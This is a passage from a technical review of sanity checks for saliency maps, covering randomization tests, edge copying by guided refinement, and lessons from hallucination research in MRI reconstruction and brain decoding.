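Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, accept that a map should depend on the weights, but they dispute ranking methods by how much their maps change. They became suspicious because guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP do badly in randomization tests, yet beat the gradient-based methods at finding patches that lower the network's output when blurred. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because blurring alters a photograph most at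 its edges, and a plain edge detector would also select those patches. Their objections to the randomization test don't depend on this comparison, though.

One of them concerns the similarity measure. SSIM is the product of two factors. The first compares the mean scores of two patches, and the second compares their patterns:

$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B)+c}{\mathrm{var}(A)+\mathrm{var}(B)+c}$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the same patch in two maps, cov is their covariance, var is the variance of the scores in each, and $c$ is a small constant. Binder and colleagues prove that, among maps with given means and no negative covariance, the expected SSIM is lowest when the covariance is zero. Pure noise achieves this minimum, so it gets the best possible result in a test where low similarity counts as good.

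A method could even ignore the model and still do well on a randomization test. Suppose it runs an edge detector and adds fresh noise with three times the edges' standard deviation. If the edges have variance 1, the noise has variance 9, so two such maps have covariance 1 and each has variance 10. The second factor of SSIM is then about 2/20, or 0.1, while an edge detector without noise would get 1. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave much like noise, so this effect may explain part of their good result.

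The other objection is that randomizing the top of a network leaves much of the computation intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a pixel, the layers above can't either, whatever their new weights are. Binder and colleagues kept the first 12 layers of VGG-16 and randomized the rest. In their LRP maps, the surface of a lake and a lawn stayed irrelevant, as they should, while the outline of a fish and the contours of fingers stayed prominent.

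Strong activations also tend to remain influential under random weights. For a single unit, Binder and colleagues bound the chance that a group of weak inputs contributes more than a group of strong ones. If the groups are the same size and their activations differ by a factor of ten, the chance is at most about 3 percent. Some networks, such as ResNet-34, also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer near ResNet-34's output, the class scores remained strongly correlated with the original scores, so a faithful map should also have changed little.

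These arguments are reasons not to judge a method by the early steps of the test or by how quickly its maps change. They are a weaker defense of guided backpropagation, because its edges remained even at the last step, after every learned layer had been randomized. Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to check whether randomization affects a map, not to compare methods that pass.

### Do the repaired tests work better?

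*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two modified tests. The first reduces the influence of noise by averaging the maps for 50 slightly noisy copies of an image before comparing the trained network with the randomized one. It also randomizes layers from the input upwards, so that no trained lower layers can pass their features on. In the example of the noisy edge detector, averaging 50 maps would cut the noise variance from 9 to 0.18 and raise the SSIM factor from 0.1 to about 0.85, which would expose the method.

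On real networks, averaging made the gradient-based methods look worse but hardly affected guided backpropagation. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. By this measure, noise explains only a small part of the original differences between methods.

The second test avoids comparing the maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the scores in each map into bins and measures how evenly they spread over the bins, then calculates the relative increase after randomizing the whole network:

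$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)}, \qquad \xi(e) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Here $e$ is the original map, $\hat e$ is the map for the randomized network, and $p_i$ is the share of scores in bin $i$. Hedström and colleagues expect a random network to produce a more disordered map, so a larger increase in disorder counts as better. Under this test, guided backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient, the reverse of the 2018 result.

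That reversal is weak evidence about imported edges, because $\xi$ ignores where the scores are. It is zero when a map moves from the cat to the dog but keeps the same set of scores, and positive when a map gets noisier but its outline stays in place. Mucsányi and colleagues describe the guided maps in the original experiment as getting noisier while the edges stay clear, so the new ranking is compatible with the old failure.

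Hedström and colleagues also scored how consistently the tests behave under small and large disturbances, from 0 to 1. Averaged over 16 settings, the original test scores 0.61, the smoothed one 0.62 and the one based on disorder 0.65. These gains are modest, and many of the differences are within measurement error. The researchers also found that every explanation method changed to some degree under randomization. All of them, including guided backpropagation, therefore pass the yes-or-no version of the test, so it excludes very little.

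### The model and the measure affect the verdict

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) applied the tests to object detectors, networks that draw boxes around objects and name them. They compared three detectors, using guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and a smoothed version of each. For 15 images, they judged by eye whether the saliency maps from a fully randomized detector still showed features such as sharp edges or a checkerboard, and used these judgments to give a sensitivity score of up to 7.

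| Detector | Guided backpropagation, plain and smoothed | Integrated gradients, plain and smoothed |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

Guided backpropagation thus gets both the best score and the worst. EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLU units, where the method would discard negative signals, so the method reduces to the ordinary gradient. In Faster R-CNN, randomization produced a checkerboard pattern that came from the architecture and kept SSIM high even when the pattern shifted across the image.

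Padmanabhan and colleagues also use the word "pass" loosely. In their results, they write that all the methods pass the weight test, but in their conclusion they write that SSD's maps are insensitive to randomization. They also report that all the methods passed their label test, on sonar images of marine debris, though for some objects only the strength and texture of the map changed.

In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), similarity measures disagreed about how much a vision transformer's built-in explanation maps changed after full randomization. The maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the originals, which suggests that almost nothing had changed. But the rank correlation was −0.163, and the top tenth of image patches overlapped by 0.109, about what chance would give. Cosine similarity stays high for smooth maps because most of their scores are close to a common average. For example, the scores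 1.1, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 have a cosine similarity of 0.99 although their order is reversed.

A raw similarity score is easier to interpret next to a baseline. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) applies integrated gradients to a weather-forecasting network and compares the trained network's attribution maps with those of five random versions. As a baseline, it also compares the random versions' maps with one another. Any similarity among those maps must come from the input, the architecture or the method. The random networks' maps always resembled one another more than they resembled the trained network's maps, so training had affected the maps.

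Some recent methods still fail randomization tests. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that SplitLRP, a variant of LRP, produced almost identical maps after the last three layers of VGG-16 were randomized, with a rank correlation of about 1.00. Given Sixt and colleagues' proof, we would expect this from methods whose maps barely depend on the top layers. The maps from two related methods in the same paper, SplitCAM and SplitGrad, changed strongly.

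Binder and colleagues' point about leftover features suggests that such maps may stay similar because the calculation behind them does too. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) measures changes in the maps and the calculation separately. It treats a backward pass as a collection of paths from the class score to the pixels, each with a probability, and compares these collections before and after randomization. The distance between them rose to about the level for fully random models, but some maps kept their structure. For one LRP rule on a vision transformer, the maps before and after randomization still had a rank correlation of 0.454, ignoring signs, and a HOG similarity of 0.469. Very different sets of paths can end at the same pixels, so a map can keep its outline even when the calculation behind it has completely changed.

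### A copied edge can pass the test

Guided refinement creates a problem that none of these repairs addresses. In joint bilateral upsampling, the finished map is $F = W(I)\,S$. Randomizing the model changes the coarse scores $S$ but not the photograph's weights $W(I)$:

$$F_{\text{trained}} - F_{\text{random}} = W(I)\,\big(S_{\text{trained}} - S_{\text{random}}\big)$$

A randomization test therefore shows whether the coarse scores depend on the model. If they do, randomizing the model changes the finished map and the tool passes, even though the photograph still determines where edges fall inside each cell.

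Suppose the trained network in the earlier two-cell example gives the cells scores of 0 and 1, and the randomized network gives them 1 and 0.

| | First cell | Second cell |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| Map, trained network | 0.12, 0.12, 0.12, 0.12 | 0.12, 0.12, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Map, randomized network | 0.88, 0.88, 0.88, 0.88 | 0.88, 0.88, 0.00, 0.00 |

The rank correlation between the two maps is −1, the largest change this measure can show. But the edge is in the same place in both maps, two pixels inside the second cell, where neither network supplied any information.

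Randomizing the weights also can't make the tool draw fine edges in new places. The guide photograph has a fixed set of fine edges, and the coarse scores only determine which of them stand out. *Guided Linear Upsampling* (2023) explains that guided methods in general, including joint bilateral upsampling, handle edges badly if the guide doesn't contain them.

HOG would partly reveal the problem, because its usual version ignores whether an edge runs from dark to bright or bright to dark. In the two-cell example, it would register the same edge both times. A low rank correlation but a high HOG similarity is therefore a warning sign for a refined map. Guided Grad-CAM failed the original test because its fine lines are prominent. A refined map made of large, evenly coloured areas with copied borders would pass more easily.

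People do build such maps. *Generating Self-Guided Dense Annotations for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation* (2018) applies the guided filter to rough maps of where each class appears, using the training photograph as the guide. The aim was to make labels for training a segmentation program, and borrowed borders are useful for that. If the filtered map were used as an explanation, we would learn nothing about those borders from a randomization test.

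### Testing the refinement separately

Finding out where the fine edges come from requires varying the coarse scores and the guide independently. The three checks below are deductions from how guided refinement works, and a brief search found no published version of them.

**One test keeps a photograph's coarse map and refines it with a different guide.** The new guide could be the same photograph mirrored, which has equally strong edges in other places. Subtracting the plain bilinear enlargement of the coarse map from both refined maps leaves only the detail that refinement added. If this detail follows the new guide, the guide determined its position. The two-cell example made such a swap with the striped photograph, and the stripes appeared in the map.

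Singh and colleagues note that joint bilateral filters follow texture and colour instead of content, so the outcome for joint bilateral upsampling is certain in advance. The check is more useful for trained tools, because nobody can predict their behaviour from a formula. *Unsharp Mask Guided Filtering* (2021) shows unwanted texture from the guide in depth maps that a trained filter had enlarged 16-fold, so training doesn't rule out the fault.

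With tools such as JAFAR and AnyUp, the analyst also has to keep the model's coarse features fixed, because the averaging weights depend on them. The swapped photograph then no longer matches the features, and a trained tool may behave oddly on a combination that wasn't in its training data. This would make a messy result hard to interpret, but not one that cleanly copied the new photograph's edges.

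**A randomization test can keep the guide fixed and shuffle the coarse scores.** If the cat's whiskers or the contour of its ear appear in the refined map for almost any arrangement of the scores, seeing them in the real map is no evidence about the classifier. The two-cell table already contains one such shuffle, where swapping the scores from 0 and 1 to 1 and 0 left the edge in the same place. Repeating the shuffle many times gives a distribution for the strength of each edge. An edge that is much stronger in the real map than in nearly all the shuffled ones reflects a contrast in the coarse scores, but its exact position can still come from the photograph.

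Randomly shuffling the coarse map exaggerates the edges between cells, because neighbouring cells in a real map usually have similar scores and shuffling puts high and low scores side by side. Flipping the coarse map, or shifting it by a few cells, keeps neighbours together and gives a fairer comparison.

One test is to enlarge the coarse scores smoothly, multiply them by the output of an ordinary edge detector, and compare the product with the tool's finished map. The product contains only the classifier's rough answer about location and the photograph's edges. If the finished map looks the same, its fine detail is no evidence that the classifier used those edges. Adebayo and colleagues compared attribution maps with an edge detector alone. The product is a closer match for Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the coarse map by a guided backpropagation map instead of an edge detector's output.

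This comparison suits maps made of lines. For a map with filled areas, a better reference is the coarse map after joint bilateral upsampling, which also contains no information about the classifier beyond its coarse scores. High similarity doesn't prove that the tool copied the image's edges, because the classifier may depend on exactly those edges. We can't tell these two possibilities apart from the finished map alone.

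All three checks test only the refinement step, so a tool that adds no detail would pass them even if its coarse scores were wrong.

### A pass is the minimum

Mucsányi and colleagues call the randomization test the bare minimum for an explanation method, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* treats it as necessary but not sufficient. Requiring a method to pass the test over many images and models is reasonable, because a map that never depends on the weights can't explain what the weights do. Requiring it to pass on every single image is too strict, since two networks may both respond to the only digit in a picture.

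Passing the test isn't sufficient, because the test compares a method only with itself and can't detect an error that the method makes on both networks. Suppose someone reverses the sign of every score in a good method's maps, so that evidence against a class appears as evidence for it. This reverses the rankings in both the trained and the random network's maps, so their rank correlation doesn't change and the reversed method passes whenever the original does.

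A score can also depend on the weights and still be wrong. Grad-CAM passed the randomization test on Inception v3, yet it highlighted animals in the dead strip of Taimeskhanov and colleagues' network. Randomizing that network would change the channel weights behind the false scores, and that change would count in Grad-CAM's favour.

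## What does research on false detail in reconstructed images teach?

A randomization test can show that a heat map depends on a model's weights, but it can't separate what the model contributed to a refined map from what the software filled in. Engineers who reconstruct medical images have a similar problem, but they can often separate the two sources exactly because they know how a scanner turns a body into data. They call false detail in the finished image hallucination, and a picture reconstructed from brain activity can be entirely hallucinated.

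### The part that the data determine

A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner doesn't record pixels. It measures how strongly the image of the body contains each of many wave patterns, from broad to fine, and software calculates the pixels from these measurements. A complete set takes a long time, so hospitals often skip some measurements and rely on the software to fill the gap. Mathematicians call this kind of task an inverse problem, because it works back from data to the object that produced them:

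$$g = H\theta + n$$

Here $\theta$ is the unknown image, written as a list of pixel values, and $g$ is the list of measurements. The operator $H$ is a table of numbers that describes how the scanner turns any image into measurements, and $n$ is noise. Engineers know $H$ and $g$ and want to find $\theta$.

With fewer measurements than pixels, many images fit the same data. The differences between them make up the null space, the set of changes to an image that leave the data unchanged. Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2020), in *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction*, use it to split an image into two parts:

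$$\theta = \underbrace{H^{+}H\theta}_{\text{measured part}} + \underbrace{(I - H^{+}H)\theta}_{\text{null-space part}}$$

$H^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, which returns the image with the smallest sum of squared pixel values among all those that fit a set of measurements. $I$ leaves an image unchanged. The data determine the measured part, apart from noise, but contain no information about the null-space part, which has to come from a prior, the assumptions that the software uses to fill in what is missing. The general version of the definition also counts as null space any pattern that the scanner picks up too weakly to distinguish from noise.

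Suppose a scanner measures only the average of four pixels and gets 0.5. The pseudoinverse returns (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). If the true image is (0, 0, 1, 1), its null-space part is (−0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which averages to zero and doesn't affect the measurement. The image (1, 1, 0, 0) has the same measured part and the opposite null-space part. All three images fit the data equally well, so if the reconstruction has an edge in the middle, that edge comes from the software's prior.

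A reconstruction can be wrong in its measured part or its null-space part, so Bhadra and colleagues define a hallucination map for each. To compute the first map, they subtract $H^{+}g$ from the measured part of the reconstruction. Anyone with the data can do this, and software can remove such errors by forcing the image to agree with the data. To compute the second map, they subtract the true object's null-space part from the reconstruction's at every pixel where the reconstruction added something. This requires the true object, which engineers have only in simulations or when they also made a complete scan.

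By these definitions, $H^{+}g$ never contains a hallucination because it adds nothing, but it can still be a poor picture because it leaves out everything in the null space.

### A learned prior on unfamiliar brains

Bhadra and colleagues simulated a simplified MRI scanner that took a third of the usual measurements, and compared three ways of filling in the rest. A U-Net, a common image-processing network, learned its prior from 2,500 scans of adult brains. PLS-TV uses a hand-designed prior that favours flat areas with few edges. Deep image prior (DIP) fits an untrained network to each scan, so its prior comes from the network's architecture alone.

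They tested all three on 69 adult scans and on 69 scans from a study of children who had undergone epilepsy surgery. In each reconstruction, they marked the regions where the null-space part had the strongest structured errors and measured how similar the image was to the truth in those regions. The table gives the median similarity (SSIM), where 1 means identical.

| Method | Source of the prior | Adults | Children |
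|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | 2,500 adult scans | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| PLS-TV | Handwritten rule | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| DIP | Network architecture | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The U-Net had a clear lead on the kind of brain it was trained on but lost it on the others. In one child's scan, it also drew false structures that the other two methods did not. The comparison is rough because the marking procedure always selects about the worst 5% of a map, even in a good reconstruction, and each method is scored only on its own marked regions. The children's scans also came from different machines, so anatomy may not be the only reason the U-Net lost its lead.

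Small errors in the simulated measurements, rather than the priors, caused some of the false structure. They produced a false shape in the images from all three methods, which was visible in an ordinary error map but not in the null-space map. Heat maps have the same two sources of error. Grad-CAM's false score in the dead strip is already in the coarse map, like a measurement error, while an outline copied from the photograph is added afterwards, like false detail from a prior.

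### Forty-nine measurements for a whole heat map

A 7 by 7 coarse map can be compared to the scanner's data, and the full-size heat map to the unknown image. If each coarse value is the average of the fine scores in its cell, the coarse map supplies 49 equations for 50,176 pixels. That leaves 50,127 directions in pixel space undetermined, or 99.9 percent. By comparison, the simulated scanner skipped only two-thirds of its measurements.

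The pseudoinverse of this operator is nearest-neighbour enlargement, the only enlargement that adds nothing from the null space. The smooth hills in bilinear enlargement come from the prior assumption that scores change gradually. In guided refinement, the photograph acts as the prior, as when it moved an edge two pixels into a cell.

An analyst can easily apply the same check on the measured part to an interpretability map, by averaging the finished map over each cell and comparing the result with the coarse scores. Bilinear enlargement fails this check because it moves score between cells. Buono and colleagues' redistribution passes it whatever outlines it uses, so passing is not evidence that the outlines are correct.

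This analogy has an important limit because fine-grained attributions, unlike scans, may have no true object. A patient either has a cyst or doesn't, and a longer scan can usually show which. A fine-grained attribution may not be defined, because coarse scores, unlike coarse depths, aren't averages of finer values. An analyst could define fine scores, for instance as the effect of masking each pixel alone, but masking pixels in groups would give different scores. Nobody can compute the null-space hallucination map without agreed true scores to subtract.

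The operator is also uncertain for a network, because a late activation's receptive field extends beyond its cell, whereas engineers know $H$ from the physics of the scanner. The figure of 50,127 therefore comes from a simplified model of enlargement, not from a measurement of any network. The weaker claim that the coarse scores can't be used to distinguish between fine patterns with the same cell averages still holds, and it doesn't require a true fine map.

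### Details pasted into brain scans

Engineers often check a reconstruction by running it through the operator and comparing the result with the real data. In *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026) call a reconstruction consistent if this result differs from the real data by less than the noise level $\varepsilon$. They prove how much false detail this check can miss.

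Let $x$ be the true image, $x'$ a reconstruction with a false detail, and $f$ the operator. Noise moves the real data at most $\varepsilon$ from $f(x)$. If $x'$ passes the check, the data also lie within $\varepsilon$ of $f(x')$, so $f(x)$ and $f(x')$ are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart. The check therefore catches every false detail that would change the data by more than twice the noise level. It can't catch a detail in the null space, because such a detail doesn't change the data.

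They also prove that some false detail is unavoidable. Suppose two realistic images fit the same data and lie a distance $D$ apart. A single reconstruction can't be closer than $D/2$ to both, so for one of the two possible patients it is wrong by at least that much. This holds for both handwritten and learned priors. A particular scan may still be free of error, because the patient may be the one that the reconstruction fits. Better measurements reduce $D$. Software can also return several different images that fit the data, which shows the doctor which details the data don't determine.

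A null space doesn't cause hallucinations if few realistic images differ by something in it. Iagaru and colleagues showed this by shrinking MNIST digits from 28 by 28 pixels to 12 by 12. No two digits in the collection have the same small version, so without noise each small image matches only one large one. A network trained on noiseless data restored 100 test digits with no hallucinations, even though its training set had no 1s, 3s or 4s. Networks trained with noise did hallucinate, and more noise made the hallucinations worse.

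One study tested whether medically important details can hide in the null space of an MRI scan by pasting details from one brain scan into another. The researchers first removed the part of each detail that the scanner would have measured, so that the altered brain would produce nearly the same data as the original. If the result still looked like a real brain, the data could not show whether the detail was there. They simulated a scan eight times faster than normal and reconstructed it with a U-Net.

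The altered brains looked realistic with blood vessels added or removed, a ventricle (a fluid-filled space in the middle of the brain) exchanged, or a cyst added. None of these changes appeared in the U-Net's reconstructions. If a patient had that cyst, the reconstruction would omit it and still agree with the data. But a mass from another patient leaves a trace in the measurements, and removing that trace changed the mass's appearance considerably. A reconstruction that agrees with the data therefore can't invent or hide the mass in its original form.

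The same test on satellite images also gave mixed results. With pixels 10 metres wide, nothing in the data distinguished intact buildings from damaged ones, but a group of houses could not be removed without a detectable change in the data. The tests show that false details can be undetectable, but not how often this happens, because the researchers deliberately made them undetectable and judged by eye whether the images looked real.

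In the equivalent test on a heat map, under the averaging model, an analyst can mirror the pattern inside every cell, so that an ear's outline bends the other way, without changing the cell averages. Moving the whole highlighted region three cells to the left does change them. The check can therefore confirm roughly where the map is bright, but it cannot verify any contour inside a cell.

Heat maps also lack the constraints on realistic images that made the MNIST digits recoverable. Anatomy rules out most of the images that fit a scan's data, and a radiologist can reject a brain that looks impossible, but nobody knows what a realistic fine-grained attribution looks like. People tend to accept one that follows the cat's outline because it looks plausible, even though it may not be faithful to the model.

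### Measuring false detail when the truth is known

An ordinary error score treats a slightly blurred background and an invented galaxy as the same kind of mistake. *CHEM* (Li, Rosellon-Inclan and colleagues, 2025) presents a measure that focuses on invented structure. It describes an image by wavelet coefficients, which record how strongly a small ripple or edge of a given size appears at each place. It then uses images with known truth to calculate an error range for each coefficient that should contain the true value 99 percent of the time. Only the part of an error that exceeds this range counts, so if the range is 0.2, an error of 0.15 adds nothing and an error of 0.5 adds 0.3.

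On blurred images of galaxies, a U-Net with 7.8 million parameters and a network with about 22,000 had similar average errors, but the smaller one scored much better on CHEM, a hallucination metric. Past a certain point in the U-Net's training, its training error kept falling while its hallucination score rose, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have chosen the later version.

CHEM and the null-space map mark only some of the same places as hallucinations. In one galaxy image, Li and colleagues took the top 1 percent of pixels from each map. The overlap was 3 to 5 percent, depending on the type of wavelet, compared with 0.5 percent by chance. One reason is that the null-space map includes any error in the unmeasured part, while CHEM includes only unusually large errors, whether or not they are in that part. Both need the true image, so neither can test an ordinary heat map.

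Li and colleagues also mention an existing "Hallucination Score" for attribution maps, which compares the number of edges found only in the map with the number in the input image. This is a sensible way to detect edges that an attribution method invents, but a map that copies all its edges from the photograph gets a perfect score of zero. An edge in a scan is false if the scanned object lacks it, whereas an edge in an attribution map can be present in the photograph even though the model never used it. A score of this kind therefore gives good results to maps with the fault that guided refinement causes.

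### Convincing pictures from shuffled brain data

Some laboratories use functional MRI, which measures activity in thousands of small blocks of the brain called voxels, to try to reconstruct the picture a person is looking at. In a typical system, a translator predicts features of the picture from the voxels, then a generator, usually a diffusion model trained on a huge collection of images, draws a picture with those features. The generator's prior is so strong that almost anything it draws looks like a photograph.

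In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (2024), Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues tested two such systems, StableDiffusionReconstruction and Brain-Diffuser. Both captured the subject of many test pictures from the Natural Scenes Dataset, which their developers had used to evaluate them. The researchers then used a dataset whose test and training pictures share no categories. When a person had looked at a simple geometric shape, the systems produced realistic images of something else. An older method without text guidance reproduced the shapes fairly well.

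The original dataset turned out to be easier than it looked. It has about 30,000 brain recordings per person, but its pictures fall into roughly 40 groups, such as airplanes, giraffes and tennis, and the test pictures come from the same groups. The translators also favour familiar answers. They use linear regression, whose prediction can be written as

$$\hat y = \sum_i m_i\, y_i$$

where $y_i$ are the features of training picture $i$ and $m_i$ is a weight that depends on the brain data. If the training features gather around 40 centres, their weighted sums tend to stay near those centres too.

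Shirakawa and colleagues compared the features predicted from brain data with those of the correct test picture and of 8,859 training pictures. For the text-related features that guide the generator, the correct picture was almost never the closest match. When they removed a whole group of pictures, such as skiing, from the training data, the predictions for that group often fell into other groups. They conclude that the systems mainly combine "classification" with "hallucination", meaning that the systems use the brain data to pick a familiar category and the generator then makes up a picture of it.

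One of the original studies generated five images for each test picture and showed the one most similar to the target. Shirakawa and colleagues repeated this after shuffling every voxel's values across the test pictures, which destroys the information about what the person saw. In the examples they show, the best of five still looked convincing, so a few well-chosen pictures prove little. Those examples are probably not typical, because a generator that picked one of 40 equally common groups at random would include the right group in five attempts only about 12 percent of the time.

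### How much of the signal does the picture need?

In *BrainBits*, Mayo, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured the generator's contribution more gradually. They compressed the data from all the voxels into a short list of numbers, called a bottleneck, and trained the rest of the system to work from that list. With 50 numbers instead of about 14,000 voxels, Brain-Diffuser kept 75 percent of its original score on one measure of visual similarity, 89 percent on pixel correlation, 95 percent on a measure of shared meaning and 100 percent on SSIM. About 16 numbers could capture most of the variation in those 50.

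These percentages overstate the result somewhat, because a system can score well without any brain data. When Mayo and colleagues trained Brain-Diffuser on random noise, it still scored about 0.48 on the measure of shared meaning. If the full system scores 0.70, a version that keeps 95 percent of that score gets 0.665, but it keeps only 84 percent of the improvement over the noise baseline. Mayo and colleagues recommend reporting this baseline along with a ceiling, the score that the generator reaches when it receives the picture's true features. The ceiling was about 0.88 for shared meaning but only about 0.3 for SSIM, so even a perfect translation from brain data to features could not have scored well on SSIM.

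A system with a small bottleneck can still use information from the brain. Fifty numbers are more than enough to specify a category, a rough layout and the overall brightness. But they are far too few to specify the leaves on a tree, so if the picture has crisp leaves, the generator must have supplied most of them.

In *BrainBits* the baseline separates some signal from none, but it doesn't separate knowing the category from knowing the picture. Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026), in *Seeing Without Seeing*, a review of attempts to reconstruct imagined pictures, propose a control that does. They define

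$$\Lambda = \mathbb{E}\big[s(\hat I(x), I)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[s(\hat I(x_{\text{null}}), I)\big]$$

where $s$ is a similarity score, $I$ the target picture, $\hat I(x)$ the reconstruction from the matching brain data $x$, and $x_{\text{null}}$ brain data from another trial. Everything else stays fixed, including the random numbers that the generator starts from.

The size of the drop depends on which other trial supplies the data. Suppose a reconstruction of a particular cat scores 0.90 with the right data, 0.50 with data recorded for an airplane and 0.88 with data recorded for a different cat. The 0.40 drop shows that the system detected a cat, but the 0.02 drop shows that hardly anything in the picture is specific to this one. Zhang and colleagues add that even a clear drop within a category doesn't confirm each visible detail.

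Common scores hide this difference. A popular test measures how often a reconstruction is closer to its target than to another picture chosen at random. Suppose there are ten equally common categories, and a system always gets the category right but recovers no other information. It will pass every comparison between categories and half of those within the same category, so it scores 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 50 = 95 percent.

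Zhang and colleagues also recommend the recovery check, which Shirakawa and colleagues had used earlier. The analyst gives the generator the target picture's true features instead of features decoded from brain activity. If the generator can't reproduce the picture, the problem is in the generator or the features, and better brain recordings won't fix it. In this check, the text-guided systems produced pictures with the right subject but a visibly different appearance, while the older method produced close copies.

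Zhang and colleagues say these proposed controls have not yet been validated. When they checked ten studies as a trial, they found that one fully reported a suitable control with mismatched data or an equivalent test, and five partly did. None reported a recovery check, although that check applies to only some of the studies.

### Drawing what a classifier represents

In *FeatInv*, Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2025) apply the same kind of generator to artificial networks. They take the last grid of features from an image classifier and train an attachment to a diffusion model to generate a natural image with similar features, which need not match the original photograph. They present the result as a picture of how the classifier perceives the input. They wanted an alternative to the plain enlargement in Grad-CAM, which they consider a strong assumption.

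For ResNet50, the method uses a grid of 7 × 7 × 2,048 = 100,352 numbers, compared with 49 scores in a coarse heat map. But the generator also adds a good deal. Its text prompt is always "a high-quality, detailed, and professional image", so it will draw sharp detail whether or not the features specify any.

Neukirch and colleagues used the consistency check from medical imaging, running the classifier on the drawn pictures. They measured the cosine similarity between each drawn picture's features and the original's, and counted how often the classifier gave both the same top label.

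| Classifier | Similarity of features | Same top label |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.40 | 63% |
| ConvNeXt | 0.61 | 76% |
| SwinV2 | 0.57 | 81% |

The similarity is much higher than in a version that received only the features' average over the grid (0.09 to 0.18), so the layout of the features influences the pictures. But a similarity of 0.40 corresponds to an angle of 66 degrees, so a detail in a ResNet50 picture may conflict with the features it is supposed to show. The match is closer for the two newer networks, and their pictures often reproduce the colours and fine details of the original.

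Matching labels are weaker evidence, because a generic picture of the right category would also produce them. Neukirch and colleagues tested each classifier on pictures reconstructed from the other classifiers' features. ResNet50 gave the expected label for 77 percent of the pictures reconstructed from SwinV2's features, but only 63 percent of those from its own. The researchers treat this transfer between networks as a sign of robustness. It also means the label score mostly reflects how recognisable a picture is, and can't show that the picture contains what ResNet50 in particular represented.

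As a same-category control, an analyst could take the features of a different tiger cat, draw a picture from them with the same random starting numbers, and compare both pictures' features with those of the original. If the second picture matched almost as well, the method would be showing little more than the category "tiger cat". Even a detail that the features specify may not affect the class score, as in Huang and Chang's vision transformer.

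### Which controls carry over to heat maps

The mismatch control carries over most directly. To test a guided refinement, the analyst keeps the photograph but replaces its coarse map with one from another photograph, preferably of a cat in about the same position. This is stricter than shuffling the scores, because the replacement map has a natural shape and highlights roughly the right area. If the detail is just as crisp after the swap, it is not evidence about this cat. Judging by the pages cited here, this use and the ones that follow are extrapolations from brain decoding.

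Researchers score reconstructions of imagined pictures, like heat maps, against a stand-in for the right answer. Nobody can observe an imagined picture, so the stand-in may be a picture that the person memorised beforehand. Zhang and colleagues point out that, if the score is a distance, using a stand-in changes it by at most the distance between the stand-in and what the person really imagined. For heat maps, the usual stand-in is a hand-drawn outline of the object, which is far from the right answer if the classifier relied on one of an animal's ears.

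An analyst can easily add a bottleneck by describing the highlighted region with four numbers (its row, column, width and brightness), drawing a smooth blob from them, and refining the blob with the same photograph. If the result looks almost the same as the real map, the model contributed only about four numbers' worth of information to the real map, however detailed it looks.

In a recovery check, the analyst starts with a fine pattern of their own, averages it over the cells, and uses the tool to refine the result. If the pattern fills the cat's outline, a guided tool will recover it fairly well, but it can't recover a patch of fur on the cat's back that has no visible border. The check shows which kinds of pattern the tool can produce, before anyone judges whether a particular result is right.

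Generating several pictures from the same features, with a generator such as FeatInv's, also helps show which details the features specify. If a collar appears in three of twenty pictures, the features don't specify a collar. If whiskers appear in all twenty, they could come from the features or from the generator's tendency to give cats whiskers. The analyst can test this by painting the whiskers out of the photograph, computing the features again and generating twenty more pictures. A similar test suits language models that describe activations in words.

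An analyst who tries several layers, methods and colour scales and keeps the most sensible-looking map is selecting for plausibility, just as the brain-decoding study selected for similarity to the target in its best-of-five result. A rule to fix these choices in advance and show randomly chosen examples would guard against this and take no extra work.

Null-space hallucination maps and CHEM don't carry over to ordinary classifiers, because both subtract a known ground truth. They become usable only if someone builds a network whose correct attribution is known beforehand.

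## Can tests with known answers, or removing pixels, settle what the model used?

A few researchers have built networks whose correct attribution they know in advance. Others take an ordinary network, remove the pixels an attribution map marks as important, and measure how the output changes. Both kinds of test can expose a bad map, but most work at the scale of whole objects or patches, so they seldom check the fine edges that guided refinement adds.

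### A network that counts coloured pixels

Researchers can design a network's images and still not know what it uses. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on synthetic images with relevant objects both in the centre and near the edge. The network reached 100 percent accuracy while ignoring the objects in the centre. Buono and colleagues' experiments with simple shapes have the same weakness.

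Zhang and colleagues therefore set the weights by hand. Their main network receives an image with patches of several known colours on a plain background, and names the colour that covers the most pixels. It does this with ordinary ReLU units. For whole numbers, the expression

$$I_{>i}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big)$$

is 1 if $x$ is greater than $i$ and 0 otherwise. Subtracting $I_{>N}$ from $I_{>N-1}$ gives a unit that responds only to the value $N$. Three such units, for red, green and blue, make a colour detector, and later layers count the pixels that each detector finds. The network has 17 layers and about 675,000 parameters. Every pixel in a coloured patch matters equally, and no background pixel matters at all.

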